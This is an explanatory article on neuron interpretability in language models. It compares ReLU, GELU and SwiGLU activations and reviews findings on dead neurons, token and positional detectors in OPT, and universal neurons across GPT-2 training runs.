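# Neuron interpretability in ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU language models

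## What a neuron is under ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU

A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that alternate attention layers, which move information between token positions, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The feed-forward layers hold roughly two thirds of the parameters, and each layer consists of thousands of small units called neurons. Neuron interpretability is the attempt to find out what kind of text activates a neuron and how the neuron then changes the model's prediction.

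Every neuron applies an activation function, a fixed curve that turns the number the neuron computes from its input into the number it passes on. The most important activation functions for language models are ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU. Engineers chose them for how well the resulting models train. It is hard to tell whether the choice also makes neurons easier or harder to interpret, because existing ReLU and SwiGLU models usually also differ in training data, size and design.

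### One neuron in a feed-forward layer

At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. A feed-forward layer takes a normalised copy of that vector, multiplies it by an input weight matrix, applies the activation function to each of the resulting numbers separately, multiplies by an output weight matrix, and adds the result back to the stream. In the notation of Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, slightly simplified:

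h′ = h + W_out f(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here h is the residual stream before the layer, x is h after normalisation, f is the activation function, and the b terms are constant offsets, which many models leave out.

The matrix form hides the neurons, but the same output is also a plain sum with one term per neuron. A neuron has a vector of input weights w, an offset b, and an output vector o as long as the residual stream. It computes

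pre-activation: z = w · x + b

activation: a = f(z)

and the layer adds a times o to the residual stream. So the input weights settle which inputs matter to the neuron, the output vector settles the direction in which the neuron can push the stream, and the activation settles how hard it pushes on this particular token, and which way along that direction.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) based an interpretation of transformers on this sum. They call a neuron's input weights a key and its output vector a value because, as in a lookup table, text that matches the key retrieves the value. The model they studied had 16 layers, a residual stream of 1,024 numbers and 4,096 ReLU neurons per layer. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about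 television shows.

They also multiplied each neuron's output vector by the matrix that the model uses to score candidate next tokens, which gives a ranking of the vocabulary. They then checked whether the top-ranked token was the one that came next in the text that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the match rate rose to about 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. The great majority of neurons still didn't match, so you generally can't infer what a neuron does from what activates it.

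### The formulas

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. They started from a random version of ReLU. Instead of multiplying z by one when it is positive and by zero when it is negative, multiply it by one with probability Φ(z) and by zero otherwise, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. A large z nearly always survives and a very negative z nearly never does. The average outcome of this lottery is

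GELU(z) = z Φ(z)

SiLU, the sigmoid linear unit, replaces Φ with the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)):

SiLU(z) = z σ(z)

Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) proposed SiLU for game-playing networks in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*. In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) used automated search to find the slightly more general form z σ(βz), which they named Swish. Swish is the straight line z/2 at β = 0 and SiLU at β = 1. At β = 1.702 it is one of the two approximations to GELU that Hendrycks and Gimpel recommend, and it approaches ReLU as β grows without limit. SiLU, GELU and ReLU are therefore approximately the same curve with an increasingly sharp bend at zero.

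Take a neuron whose pre-activation is −2 on one token and 3 on another.

| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | about −0.046 | about −0.24 |
| 3 | 3 | about 3.00 | about 2.86 |

The choice of activation function hardly matters when a neuron's pre-activation z is positive. When z is negative, a ReLU neuron adds nothing to the residual stream, while a GELU or SiLU neuron adds a small amount of its output vector with the sign reversed. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, which it reaches near z = −1.28, and it approaches zero as z decreases further.

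SwiGLU changes more than the curve. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gave each neuron a second vector of input weights, so that a gated neuron computes two pre-activations from the same input:

gate value: g = w₁ · x

linear value: ℓ = w₂ · x

activation: a = SiLU(g) × ℓ

ReGLU and GEGLU are the same construction with ReLU or GELU applied to the gate value. Because the linear value passes through no curve and can take either sign, the activation can be any positive or negative number. Some cases, with numbers close to those above:

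| Gate value | Linear value | SwiGLU activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | about +5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | about −5.7 |
| −2 | −3 | about +0.7 |
| −2 | 3 | about −0.7 |

A negative gate value usually means a weak activation, but with a gate value of −1.28 and a linear value of 20, the activation is about −5.6, nearly as strong as the one in the second row.

### Why models moved to gates

Shazeer tested the variants by training the same 12-layer encoder-decoder model on the same data, with parameters and computation matched. After the full run, the log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was almost the same with ReLU (1.677) and GELU (1.679). Adding a gate lowered it more, to 1.645 for ReGLU, 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GEGLU. Even a gate with no curve, which just multiplies two linear values, reached 1.648. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited the result to "divine benevolence".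 *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues from a mathematical analysis of two-layer networks that gates make training converge faster. In its experiments, gates had little effect on the gap between training loss and test loss. These findings concern training and loss, and don't show whether gates make neurons easier to interpret.

A gated layer has three weight matrices where an ordinary layer has two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count fixed. A gated model of the same size therefore has a third fewer neurons, each with more complicated behaviour. Comparing SwiGLU neurons with GELU neurons at equal parameter count also means comparing a narrower layer with a wider one.

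SwiGLU is now the usual choice in open models. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists Google's PaLM, Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen among the families that adopted it, and the dense Qwen3 models still use it, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026). According to the same paper, Google's Gemma and its earlier T5-v1.1 use a GELU gate. GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of research models from EleutherAI, use plain GELU, and Meta's OPT uses plain ReLU. A good deal of neuron research uses these older models, so much of what people know about neurons comes from activation functions that newer models no longer use.

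### When is a neuron active?

Under ReLU, a neuron is active when its activation is not zero. Geva and colleagues counted active neurons on 4,000 pieces of text and found that a typical piece activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. The layer's activation sparsity, the share of activations that are exactly zero on a typical token, was therefore 50% to 90%.

Activation sparsity is easy to confuse with the presence of dead neurons, which never activate on any token of a large and varied body of text. A layer of 4,096 neurons would have a sparsity of 90% if each neuron were active on a different tenth of all tokens. It would have the same sparsity if about 3,690 neurons were dead and the other 410 or so were active on every token. The difference matters for interpretation because the neurons in the first case might be specialised detectors, while those in the second are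 either always on or never used.

The ReLU definition of an active neuron isn't useful for GELU. Apart from rounding, a GELU activation is zero only when the pre-activation is exactly zero, so by that definition practically every neuron is active on every token and none is dead. Researchers have to choose a threshold instead, and the choice affects which neurons count as active. If a neuron counts as active when its activation exceeds 0.1 in absolute value, a pre-activation of −2 makes a SiLU neuron active (−0.24) but leaves a GELU neuron inactive (−0.046). Such cases are not rare. Ramachandran and colleagues found that a large share of pre-activations in an image network trained with Swish lay between −5 and 0, where the curve dips below zero. A threshold on the activation also ignores the length of the output vector. An activation of 0.05 on a long output vector can change the residual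 stream more than an activation of 1 on a short one.

The size of a SwiGLU neuron's activation is not enough to interpret it either. The gate value and the linear value can each be positive or negative, which gives four sign combinations, and the activation is positive whenever both values have the same sign. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting gated neurons, sorts a neuron's text examples by sign combination because the combinations can have quite different functions. Reversing the sign of all the neuron's linear weights and every entry in its output vector reverses the sign of its activations but doesn't change the model's behaviour, so the sign of the activation means little by itself. A statement such as "this neuron activates positively on French text" is informative only if the direction of the output vector is also given.

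### Why anyone expects neurons to mean something

A layer's activations form a vector, which we can describe in any set of coordinates. Neurons are one such set, and we need a reason to expect them to be more meaningful than the others.

For some vectors inside a transformer, such as the residual stream, there is no reason to expect individual coordinates to be more meaningful than other directions. The residual stream passes mostly through linear operations, so one could rotate it, undo the rotation in the weights of every layer that takes it as input, and have a model with identical behaviour and completely different coordinates. Researchers therefore have to search for any meaningful directions in it.

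When an activation function acts on each coordinate separately, rotating the layer's coordinates can change the computation. Suppose that two neurons have pre-activations (1, −1). ReLU gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. They think it only makes sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable when such a basis exists.

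A model has an incentive to align a concept with a single neuron because it can then switch the concept on or off with one threshold, without disturbing other concepts. If the concept is spread across twenty neurons, each applies its nonlinearity separately to its share, which also distorts anything else that uses those neurons. Some experimental evidence supports the activation function as the cause of this alignment. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports experiments with activation functions whose special directions were rotated away from the ordinary coordinate axes. The networks' representations aligned with the rotated directions, which is hard to explain if the ordinary axes were special for some other reason.

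All the functions above privilege the neuron basis. In a gated layer, the multiplication would do so even without a curved activation function, because it also pairs coordinates one at a time. The rotation argument shows only that there is some incentive to align features with neurons. How strong that incentive is under each function has to be measured. The argument does not support the assumption that a sharper bend makes the incentive stronger, which would put ReLU ahead of GELU and GELU ahead of SiLU.

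### Why many neurons mean several things

Many neurons do not correspond to a single concept. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic if it activates for exactly one feature, meaning a property of the input that most people would recognise, and polysemantic if it activates for several unrelated features. A well-known polysemantic neuron in an image model responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated things together than that these inputs share some deep property.

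The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) presents the core of it as a pigeonhole argument, in which each feature cannot have its own neuron if there are more features than neurons. Sharing neurons is tolerable because most features are rare, and two features that share neurons interfere only when both are present. A high-dimensional space also has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

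*Toy Models of Superposition* shows this happening in networks small enough to plot. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers call it "very unclear" how far this carries over to real networks.

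Because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, it makes features more likely to align with individual neurons. But it also sets small values to zero, which filters out some of the interference that superposition causes and makes superposition less harmful to the network's performance. A harder cut-off at zero therefore does not necessarily give cleaner neurons, and might just help the network represent more features in superposition.

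In real language models, the evidence is mixed and varies with depth. Gurnee and colleagues trained simple classifiers that could use only a handful of neurons, sometimes just one, to detect more than 100 features in seven Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many word sequences, such as "social security", through combinations of neurons that each responded to many unrelated sequences. Middle layers contained neurons that seemed to represent a single broad feature, such as whether the text is Python code. They do not call those neurons monosemantic, because conclusive claims of that sort "remain methodologically out of reach". One difficulty is deciding what counts as a single feature, since a neuron that seems to detect French might detect only French nouns. All seven models use GELU, so the study cannot separate the effect of the activation function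 from everything else about Pythia.

Many researchers have responded to superposition by analyzing sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. These are separate networks trained to re-express a layer's activations as a much larger set of rarely active features. Researchers disagree about whether they are worth the extra effort. The title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states one side of the argument, and Gerstner and Schütze point to several recent studies in which sparse autoencoders failed to beat simpler baselines. Neurons have the undisputed advantage of being part of the model itself, so nobody has to train a second network to find them.

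### How researchers decide that a neuron is interpretable

The easiest evidence to collect is firing statistics, which measure how often a neuron activates, how strongly, and on which tokens. Software can collect these for every neuron in a model, but they don't establish what a neuron represents, since one that activates on one token in a thousand may still respond to four unrelated things. They also bias comparisons between activation functions. ReLU outputs exactly zero for all negative inputs, so a finding that ReLU neurons are sparser than GELU neurons partly reflects how the functions are defined.

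Human judgement of top examples gets closer to what people mean by interpretable. Geva and colleagues took 160 neurons, ten per layer, and had graduate students look for patterns in the 25 texts that activated each one most. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the texts. But they found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, which is also roughly what one would expect if the neurons were polysemantic. Only one person judged each neuron, and that person knew there was a pattern to look for. The later comparison of GELU with an activation function called SoLU used blinded raters. Judging top examples also misses everything below the top of a neuron's activation range. Gerstner and Schütze describe a SwiGLU neuron whose clearest examples, all connected with the word "again", had activations too small to appear in an ordinary list of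 the strongest.

Explanation scores automate the judgement of how interpretable a neuron is. One language model writes a short description of the neuron, and a model given only that description predicts the neuron's activations on new text. The score is the accuracy of those predictions. This method scales to whole models, but a low score may reflect a poor description rather than a neuron that is hard to interpret.

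Other researchers train the same architecture several times from different random starting weights and look for universal neurons, whose activations correlate strongly with those of some neuron in the other copies. A universal neuron is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but the method can miss an interpretable neuron that formed only once, and it does not show what a neuron means.

Another measure is a neuron's causal effect, which researchers test by setting its activation to zero or another value and recording how the model's predictions change. This is the only one of these measures that directly tests what the neuron does, but it can miss a neuron's role if other neurons compensate for its removal. A large effect also doesn't guarantee a simple meaning, because a polysemantic neuron may matter a great deal in several unrelated contexts.

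## ReLU neurons in OPT: dead neurons, n-gram detectors and positional neurons

A ReLU neuron's activation on a given token is either exactly zero or positive, so the neuron can be recorded as inactive or active on that token. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ignored the size of activations and examined only the tokens and text positions at which each neuron was active.

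The researchers studied OPT, Meta's openly available counterpart to GPT-3, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Their method only requires running text through the model, which they did one layer at a time on a single GPU. To count dead neurons, they used more than 20 million tokens from Wikipedia, Reddit, Hacker News, Stack Exchange, PubMed abstracts, legal documents, European Parliament proceedings, mathematics problems and computer code. For their other analyses, they used a smaller collection of more than 5 million tokens.

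The OPT models are reasonably comparable with one another. Meta trained all of them with ReLU on the same corpus of roughly 180 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048 tokens, although depth, width, learning rate and batch size vary between model sizes (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, *OPT*, 2022). The neuron study can show how ReLU neurons differ between small and large models. Because every model uses ReLU, the study can't show by itself that ReLU caused any of its findings.

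### Dead neurons

In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead, meaning they were inactive on all 20 million tokens. Almost all the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their live neurons were active on a smaller share of tokens. These live neurons were least often active in the layers with the most dead neurons.

Voita and colleagues explain this by the ratio of concepts to neurons. Early layers mostly deal with shallow, discrete patterns such as particular words, and the number of these is limited. A large model can dedicate a neuron to each of many such patterns and still have neurons left over. Later layers deal with meaning, where the possible distinctions far outnumber the neurons, so every neuron is used. The models' sizes make this explanation plausible. OPT-66B has 36,864 neurons in each layer, as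 many as the 125M model has in all 12 of its layers combined, and both models use the same token vocabulary.

This hypothesis fits the pattern, but nobody counted the concepts. The researchers note that a neuron that looks dead might respond to something so rare that it didn't occur in their sample. They think this would further support their account, since a neuron that responds only to a very rare pattern is also a dedicated neuron. But if the account is compatible with both truly dead neurons and very rarely active ones, finding neurons that never activate is not much of a test of it.

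Whether a neuron appears dead depends on the sample size. A neuron that is active on an average of one token in 20 million has about a 37% chance of never being active in a sample of 20 million tokens, if its activations are independent. Over a training corpus of 180 billion tokens, the same neuron would have been active about 9,000 times, which might well be enough for it to learn something. Deleting it would damage whatever rare skill it supports, whereas deleting a truly dead neuron would not change the model at all.

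### Neurons that detect particular tokens

The live neurons in the early layers include some of the simplest ones that anyone has found in a language model. Voita and colleagues looked for neurons that are active if and only if the current token is one of a few specific tokens, whatever came before it. Their test has three steps:

1. Keep the neurons for which between one and five different tokens account for at least 95% of activations.
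2. Among those tokens, keep the ones that activate the neuron at least 95% of the times they occur.
3. Count the neuron as a token detector if the remaining tokens together still account for at least 95% of its activations.

A neuron that is active on 970 of 1,000 occurrences of "weather" and on 30 other tokens would pass, because "weather" nearly always activates it and accounts for 97% of its activations. If it were active on only half the occurrences of "weather", it would depend on context and fail at step 2. It would also fail if it were active on 200 other tokens instead of 30, scattered over many words, because "weather" would then account for only 83% of its activations. The researchers excluded the start-of-text marker from these calculations because it accounts for most of the activations of many neurons.

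The 66B model has 5,351 token detectors. Most respond to several forms of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles", with and without a preceding space. Together they cover more than 10,000 different tokens, so each detector covers about two on average, or more if some tokens have several detectors.

The token detectors make up only about 0.23% of the neurons in OPT-66B. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) puts the model's feed-forward layers at 43.4 billion parameters spread over 64 layers, which fits 36,864 neurons per layer and about 2.36 million in total. Even if all the detectors were in the first half of the network, and 70% of the neurons in every layer there were dead, only about 1.5% of the live neurons in that half would be token detectors.

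This is partly because the test is strict. A neuron that responds to "weather" only in discussions of the climate fails it, and so does one that responds equally to ten forms of a verb. Many more neurons pass only the first step. The researchers report that, in the largest models, a substantial proportion of the live neurons in the first half of the network activate almost entirely on five tokens or fewer. So 5,351 probably underestimates the number of early neurons with a simple connection to particular words. However, the test records only whether a neuron activates, not how strongly, so it can't show whether the activations are large enough to matter.

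Some neurons detect longer n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The researchers applied the same two 95% conditions to runs of three tokens, allowing up to 50 different runs per neuron. Larger models again had more detectors. The number of three-token runs with a detector jumped at 30 billion parameters, while the number of single tokens with a detector grew more gradually.

The detectors for different tokens sit in different layers. No layer of the 66B model covers more than about 1,500 tokens, and each layer mostly covers tokens that the layers below it don't. Voita and colleagues compare this to an ensemble, in which many models work in parallel on different parts of a problem. In a strictly sequential process, one would expect each layer to build on the tokens the previous layer detected. Models with at least 13 billion parameters already have many token detectors in the first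 layer, whereas in smaller models the number rises with depth before it falls.

This finding is compatible with that of Gurnee and colleagues, who found that Pythia's early layers represent word sequences with polysemantic neurons. That study began with chosen sequences and examined how the model represents them, while Voita and colleagues searched all the early neurons for ones that pass a strict test. If roughly one live neuron in a hundred passes, the great majority could still be as polysemantic as the neurons in Pythia. The different results therefore need not come from OPT using ReLU and Pythia using GELU. The largest model in the Pythia study was also about a tenth of the size of OPT-66B, and detectors become more common with size.

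### How detectors suppress their own trigger

At the start of the network, the residual stream at each position holds the current token's embedding (the vector the model has learned for it) and information about position. By the end, it has to represent a prediction of the next token. Researchers usually assumed that information about the current token is gradually obscured by what the layers add. Token detectors suggest that the model also removes this information directly.

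Geva and colleagues interpreted a neuron's effect from the tokens its output vector makes more likely. Voita and colleagues also looked at the tokens it makes less likely. A neuron in layer 5 of the 66B model detects forms of the word "weather". Its output vector most strongly promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which are natural continuations. The tokens it suppresses most include "weather" and "Weather", which activate the neuron, and the unrelated word fragments "bart" and "antry". A neuron in layer 10 that detects "school" promotes "girl", "boy", "House" and "district", and all the suppressed tokens shown are forms of "school".

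The output vectors of more than 80% of the token detectors point away from the tokens that activate them. If the vectors pointed in random directions, about half would do so. The examples still leave some room for doubt, because the trigger is not always as close to the bottom of the ranking as it is for "school".

Whether this removes information is less certain. The word "weather" is hardly ever followed by another "weather", so a neuron that only made immediate repetition less likely would have much the same output vector. Both accounts might be true of the same neuron. The evidence for suppression comes from the weights alone. One could distinguish the two accounts by switching detectors off and checking whether later layers then contain more information about the current token.

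We can read a neuron's effect from its output vector this simply only because ReLU activations are never negative. Whenever the "weather" neuron is active, it promotes "patterns" and suppresses "weather". A SwiGLU neuron with the same output vector could also have negative activations, which would reverse both effects, so the list of promoted tokens would describe only its positive activations.

### Positional neurons

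While looking for dead neurons, the researchers noticed some that were active only on the first few tokens of a text, whatever the text was about. To search for others systematically, they measured the mutual information between each neuron's activity and the token's position. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero if the two are independent.

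They ran full-length texts of T = 2,048 tokens through the model, so every position occurred equally often. Let r(p) be the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position p, and r the share of all tokens on which it is active. The mutual information is then

I = (1/T) Σ [ r(p) log( r(p) / r ) + (1 − r(p)) log( (1 − r(p)) / (1 − r) ) ]

where the sum runs over all positions p from 1 to T. The first term inside the brackets compares how often the neuron is active at one position with how often it is active in general, and the second does the same for being inactive. If r(p) equals r at every position, all the logarithms are zero and so is I. If a neuron is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second, I is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms, which is the largest possible value.

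The researchers counted a neuron as positional if I exceeded 0.05. A neuron that is active on 30% of tokens in the first half of the text and 70% in the second scores about 0.08, so it counts, although its activity on any given token must depend heavily on something besides position. But a neuron that is active only on the first ten tokens of every text scores about 0.03, even though position completely determines its activity, because it is so rarely active. The threshold would therefore miss many of the neurons that prompted the search.

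They sorted the positional neurons by how the frequency of activation changes along the text:

| Type | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Oscillatory | Active and inactive ranges alternate repeatedly |
| Both extremes | Always active in some range and never in another, without oscillating; typically switches once, at a certain position |
| One extreme | Always active in some range, or never active in some range, but not both |
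| Other | Frequency depends on position but stays away from 0% and 100% |

The first three types also have weaker versions, in which the frequency gets close to 0% or 100% without reaching it. In its strong form, an oscillatory neuron's activity depends only on position, so it is the same for encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code. Ten such neurons in the second layer of the 125M model have nearly the same pattern, each shifted by a different amount. Together they cover every position, and none is redundant.

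These neurons don't fit Geva and colleagues' description of feed-forward layers as key-value memories. The strong positional neurons match no textual pattern, and their output vectors don't seem to favour any meaningful set of tokens. Reading the texts that activate them most would therefore not show what they respond to.

Oscillatory neurons are the most common type in models below 6.7 billion parameters and don't occur in the larger ones. From 13B to 66B, the neurons that reach both extremes disappear as well, and more of the remaining neurons reach only one extreme. Voita and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models rely less on absolute position and more on something meaningful.

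Another possible explanation comes from their own experiments. They trained a 125M model with the standard OPT setup on a smaller dataset and examined it after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches. All three versions had strong positional neurons, but only the last had oscillatory ones. Zhang and colleagues list batches of 0.5 or 1 million tokens for the OPT models up to 2.7B, and of 2 or 4 million for those from 6.7B to 66B. Over their schedule of 300 billion tokens, the smaller models would have received at least 300,000 weight updates and the larger ones at most 150,000. So the larger models may lack oscillatory neurons because they had fewer updates. This is only suggestive, since a larger model may learn more from each update, but it means the trend can't be attributed to size alone.

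*The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) lists OPT among the models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position during training. The model adds this vector to the token's embedding, so a neuron in an early layer can pick out particular positions without much computation. Voita and colleagues trained the 125M model with and without position embeddings, for 300,000 batches each. The model without them still developed many strong positional neurons but no oscillatory ones, so these finer patterns seem to depend on position embeddings.

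Both of those models used ReLU, so the experiment doesn't show whether the activation function also matters. Positional neurons don't require ReLU, though, since GPT-2 also has them and uses GELU with learned position embeddings.

### The 350M model

Unlike the other OPT models, OPT-350M has no dead neurons, and the neurons in its early layers don't concentrate their activity on a few tokens or short sequences. It does have positional neurons.

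Voita and colleagues point to where the 350M model applies normalisation. The other OPT models normalise the residual stream before each attention or feed-forward layer, while the 350M model applies the normalisation after each layer. They conclude that such "seemingly minor implementation details" can affect interpretability quite significantly. The placement of the normalisation is the most obvious explanation, but it is hard to be sure with only one model of this kind.

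This exception also makes the explanation based on concepts and neurons seem incomplete. The 350M model has about 98,000 neurons, more than two and a half times as many as the 125M model, and Meta trained both on the same corpus with the same vocabulary. If dead neurons appeared simply because a model had more neurons than shallow patterns, the 350M model should have more of them than the 125M model, but it has none. It also uses ReLU like all the others, so ReLU cannot be sufficient to produce either dead neurons or specialised early ones.

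### How much of this is due to ReLU?

In theory, ReLU can cause dead neurons because training adjusts a neuron's weights in proportion to the slope of its activation function, and ReLU's slope is zero for all negative pre-activations. If a neuron's pre-activation becomes negative on every token in the training data, its input weights and output vector stop receiving a learning signal. GELU and SiLU have a small but non-zero slope over much of the negative range, which gives a neuron some chance of recovering.

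*Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) argues against the standard account that neurons die by accident, when an unusual batch of data pushes them too far into the negative range. In its experiments, very few neurons switched off during the first 8,000 steps of training, when the learning rate was highest and accidents should have been most likely, but many switched off later. Some neurons that had appeared dead on one batch later became active again, which can happen because earlier layers keep changing a neuron's input. These results fit the idea that neurons go unused for a reason, although being inactive on one batch is a much weaker condition than being inactive on 20 million tokens.

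T5-Base, another ReLU model, shows no sign of dead neurons. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) ran 409,600 tokens through this encoder-decoder model from Google. Every neuron in the first encoder layer was active on some tokens, and the least active one was active on about 0.001% of them, or roughly four. The other layers looked similar. The model was still sparse, with only about 3% of its activations above zero on average.

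The difference in sample size can't explain this result, because the OPT sample was about 50 times as large, and a larger sample gives every neuron more chances to activate. Model size might explain some of it, because T5-Base's layers are only as wide as those of the smallest OPT model, and dead neurons are most common in the largest. The two families also differ in their training task and data. T5 learned to fill in missing stretches of text, and its encoder uses the words on both sides of each position.

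Dead neurons also occur in models that don't use ReLU. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) studied models trained with Muon, a recent optimizer (the algorithm that updates a model's weights during training). In Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model with GELU gates, they counted about 5,630 dead neurons out of 524,288, concentrated in the early layers as in OPT. In the first layer of another gated model, Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of neurons were dead. Almost exactly the same neurons were dead on web text, mathematics and code, so they probably weren't specialized for a subject missing from one of the datasets.

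Dewulf and colleagues defined "dead" differently for these gated neurons. A neuron had to have unusually weak activations for its layer and an unusually small share in the weight changes that Muon would make. They describe their check of these two public models as preliminary. Their own training experiments are more informative about the cause. With Muon, a SwiGLU neuron that receives a weak learning signal tends to receive small updates, which can keep it from ever becoming useful. When they kept SwiGLU but modified the optimizer so that all neurons in a layer received updates of similar size, the dead neurons disappeared. Muon didn't cause the dead neurons in OPT, because Meta trained OPT with AdamW. But the experiment shows that the choice of optimizer alone can determine whether a model has dead neurons.

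For token detectors, the case for ReLU is even weaker, because there is no comparable evidence on models with other activation functions. Voita and colleagues suggest that ReLU helps interpretability because "exact zeros in the model are inherently interpretable". Zeros make their test easier to apply, since it needs no threshold for counting a neuron as active. But a GELU neuron with a large activation on "weather" and tiny negative activations on all other tokens might serve the same function as its ReLU counterpart and still fail a test based on exact zeros.

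*ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) compares the performance and activation sparsity of 1.3B OPT models trained from scratch on the same data with ReLU, GELU and SiLU. ReLU gave much sparser activations, and *Sparsing Law* (2024) reports that more training data makes ReLU models sparser still but SiLU models less sparse. Neither comparison includes a count of the neurons that respond to a single word. Running the token-detector test on the three 1.3B models, with the same threshold for all of them, would show whether ReLU produces more such neurons or just makes them easier to find.

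## GELU neurons in GPT-2: which ones recur across training runs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for universal neurons, which recur across copies of a model that differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. Unlike a test for token detectors, this method can find types of neuron that nobody has thought of in advance. They expected universal neurons to be monosemantic more often than other neurons.

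The researchers studied five copies each of GPT2-small and GPT2-medium, from a public replication of OpenAI's GPT-2. The small model has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, and the medium one has 24 layers of 4,096, which makes 98,304 neurons in the medium model. They repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M. All the models use GELU. Because the copies share their architecture and training data, the researchers intended the result as a rough upper bound on how often neurons recur across models that differ in more ways.

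### Excess correlation

Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of mixed text through the models and computed the correlation between the activations of every neuron in one copy, a, and those of every neuron in each of the other four, b to e. A correlation of 1 means that two neurons' activations rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. For GPT2-medium, there are about 9.7 billion correlations for each pair of copies. The researchers didn't have to store the activations, because they could compute the correlations from running totals of each neuron's activations, their squares, and the products for each pair of neurons.

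A strong best match doesn't prove that the other copy has an equivalent neuron. If much of a layer's activity changes together, say between prose and computer code, a neuron may correlate with almost anything in that layer. The researchers therefore repeated the search after replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures, each a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer. The weights came from a random Gaussian matrix, which acts approximately as a rotation, so the mixtures carry essentially the same information as the neurons but don't line up with them. If the neuron basis weren't special, the mixtures should provide equally good matches.

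The excess correlation of neuron i is the difference between the two searches, averaged over the other copies:

excess(i) = average over copies m of [ max ρ(i, neurons of m) − max ρ(i, mixtures of m) ]

where ρ is the correlation and each maximum runs over the whole of copy m.

As a small example of the mixing, suppose that a neuron in copy a has activations (0, 0, 0, 4) on four tokens, and that copy b has two neurons, with activations (0, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 2, 0). The best correlation is 1, with the first. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives (0, 0, 1.41, 1.41) and (0, 0, −1.41, 1.41), whose correlations with the original neuron are 0.58 and 0.82. The excess correlation is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18, which is low because a mixture of only two neurons still resembles each of them. In a layer of 4,096 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, the best mixture would have a correlation of only about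 0.06 with a neuron that has a perfect counterpart.

With four other copies, the calculation might look like this for two invented neurons:

| | b | c | d | e | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1, best neuron | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Neuron 1, best mixture | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Neuron 2, best neuron | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Neuron 2, best mixture | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

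Neuron 1 has an excess correlation of 0.66 and neuron 2 has 0.40. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation exceeded 0.5, so neuron 2 would not qualify, even though it has strong matches in every copy.

### How many neurons recur

In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, or 1.27%. The researchers report a slightly lower share, 1.23%, which would be about 1,210 neurons. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small.

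A neuron with a close counterpart in one copy usually had one in the others too. For the universal neurons in GPT2-medium, the correlation between a neuron and its counterpart was on average only 0.105 higher in the best-matching copy than in the worst. Counterparts also tended to be at similar depths, which suggests that particular layers specialise in particular computations.

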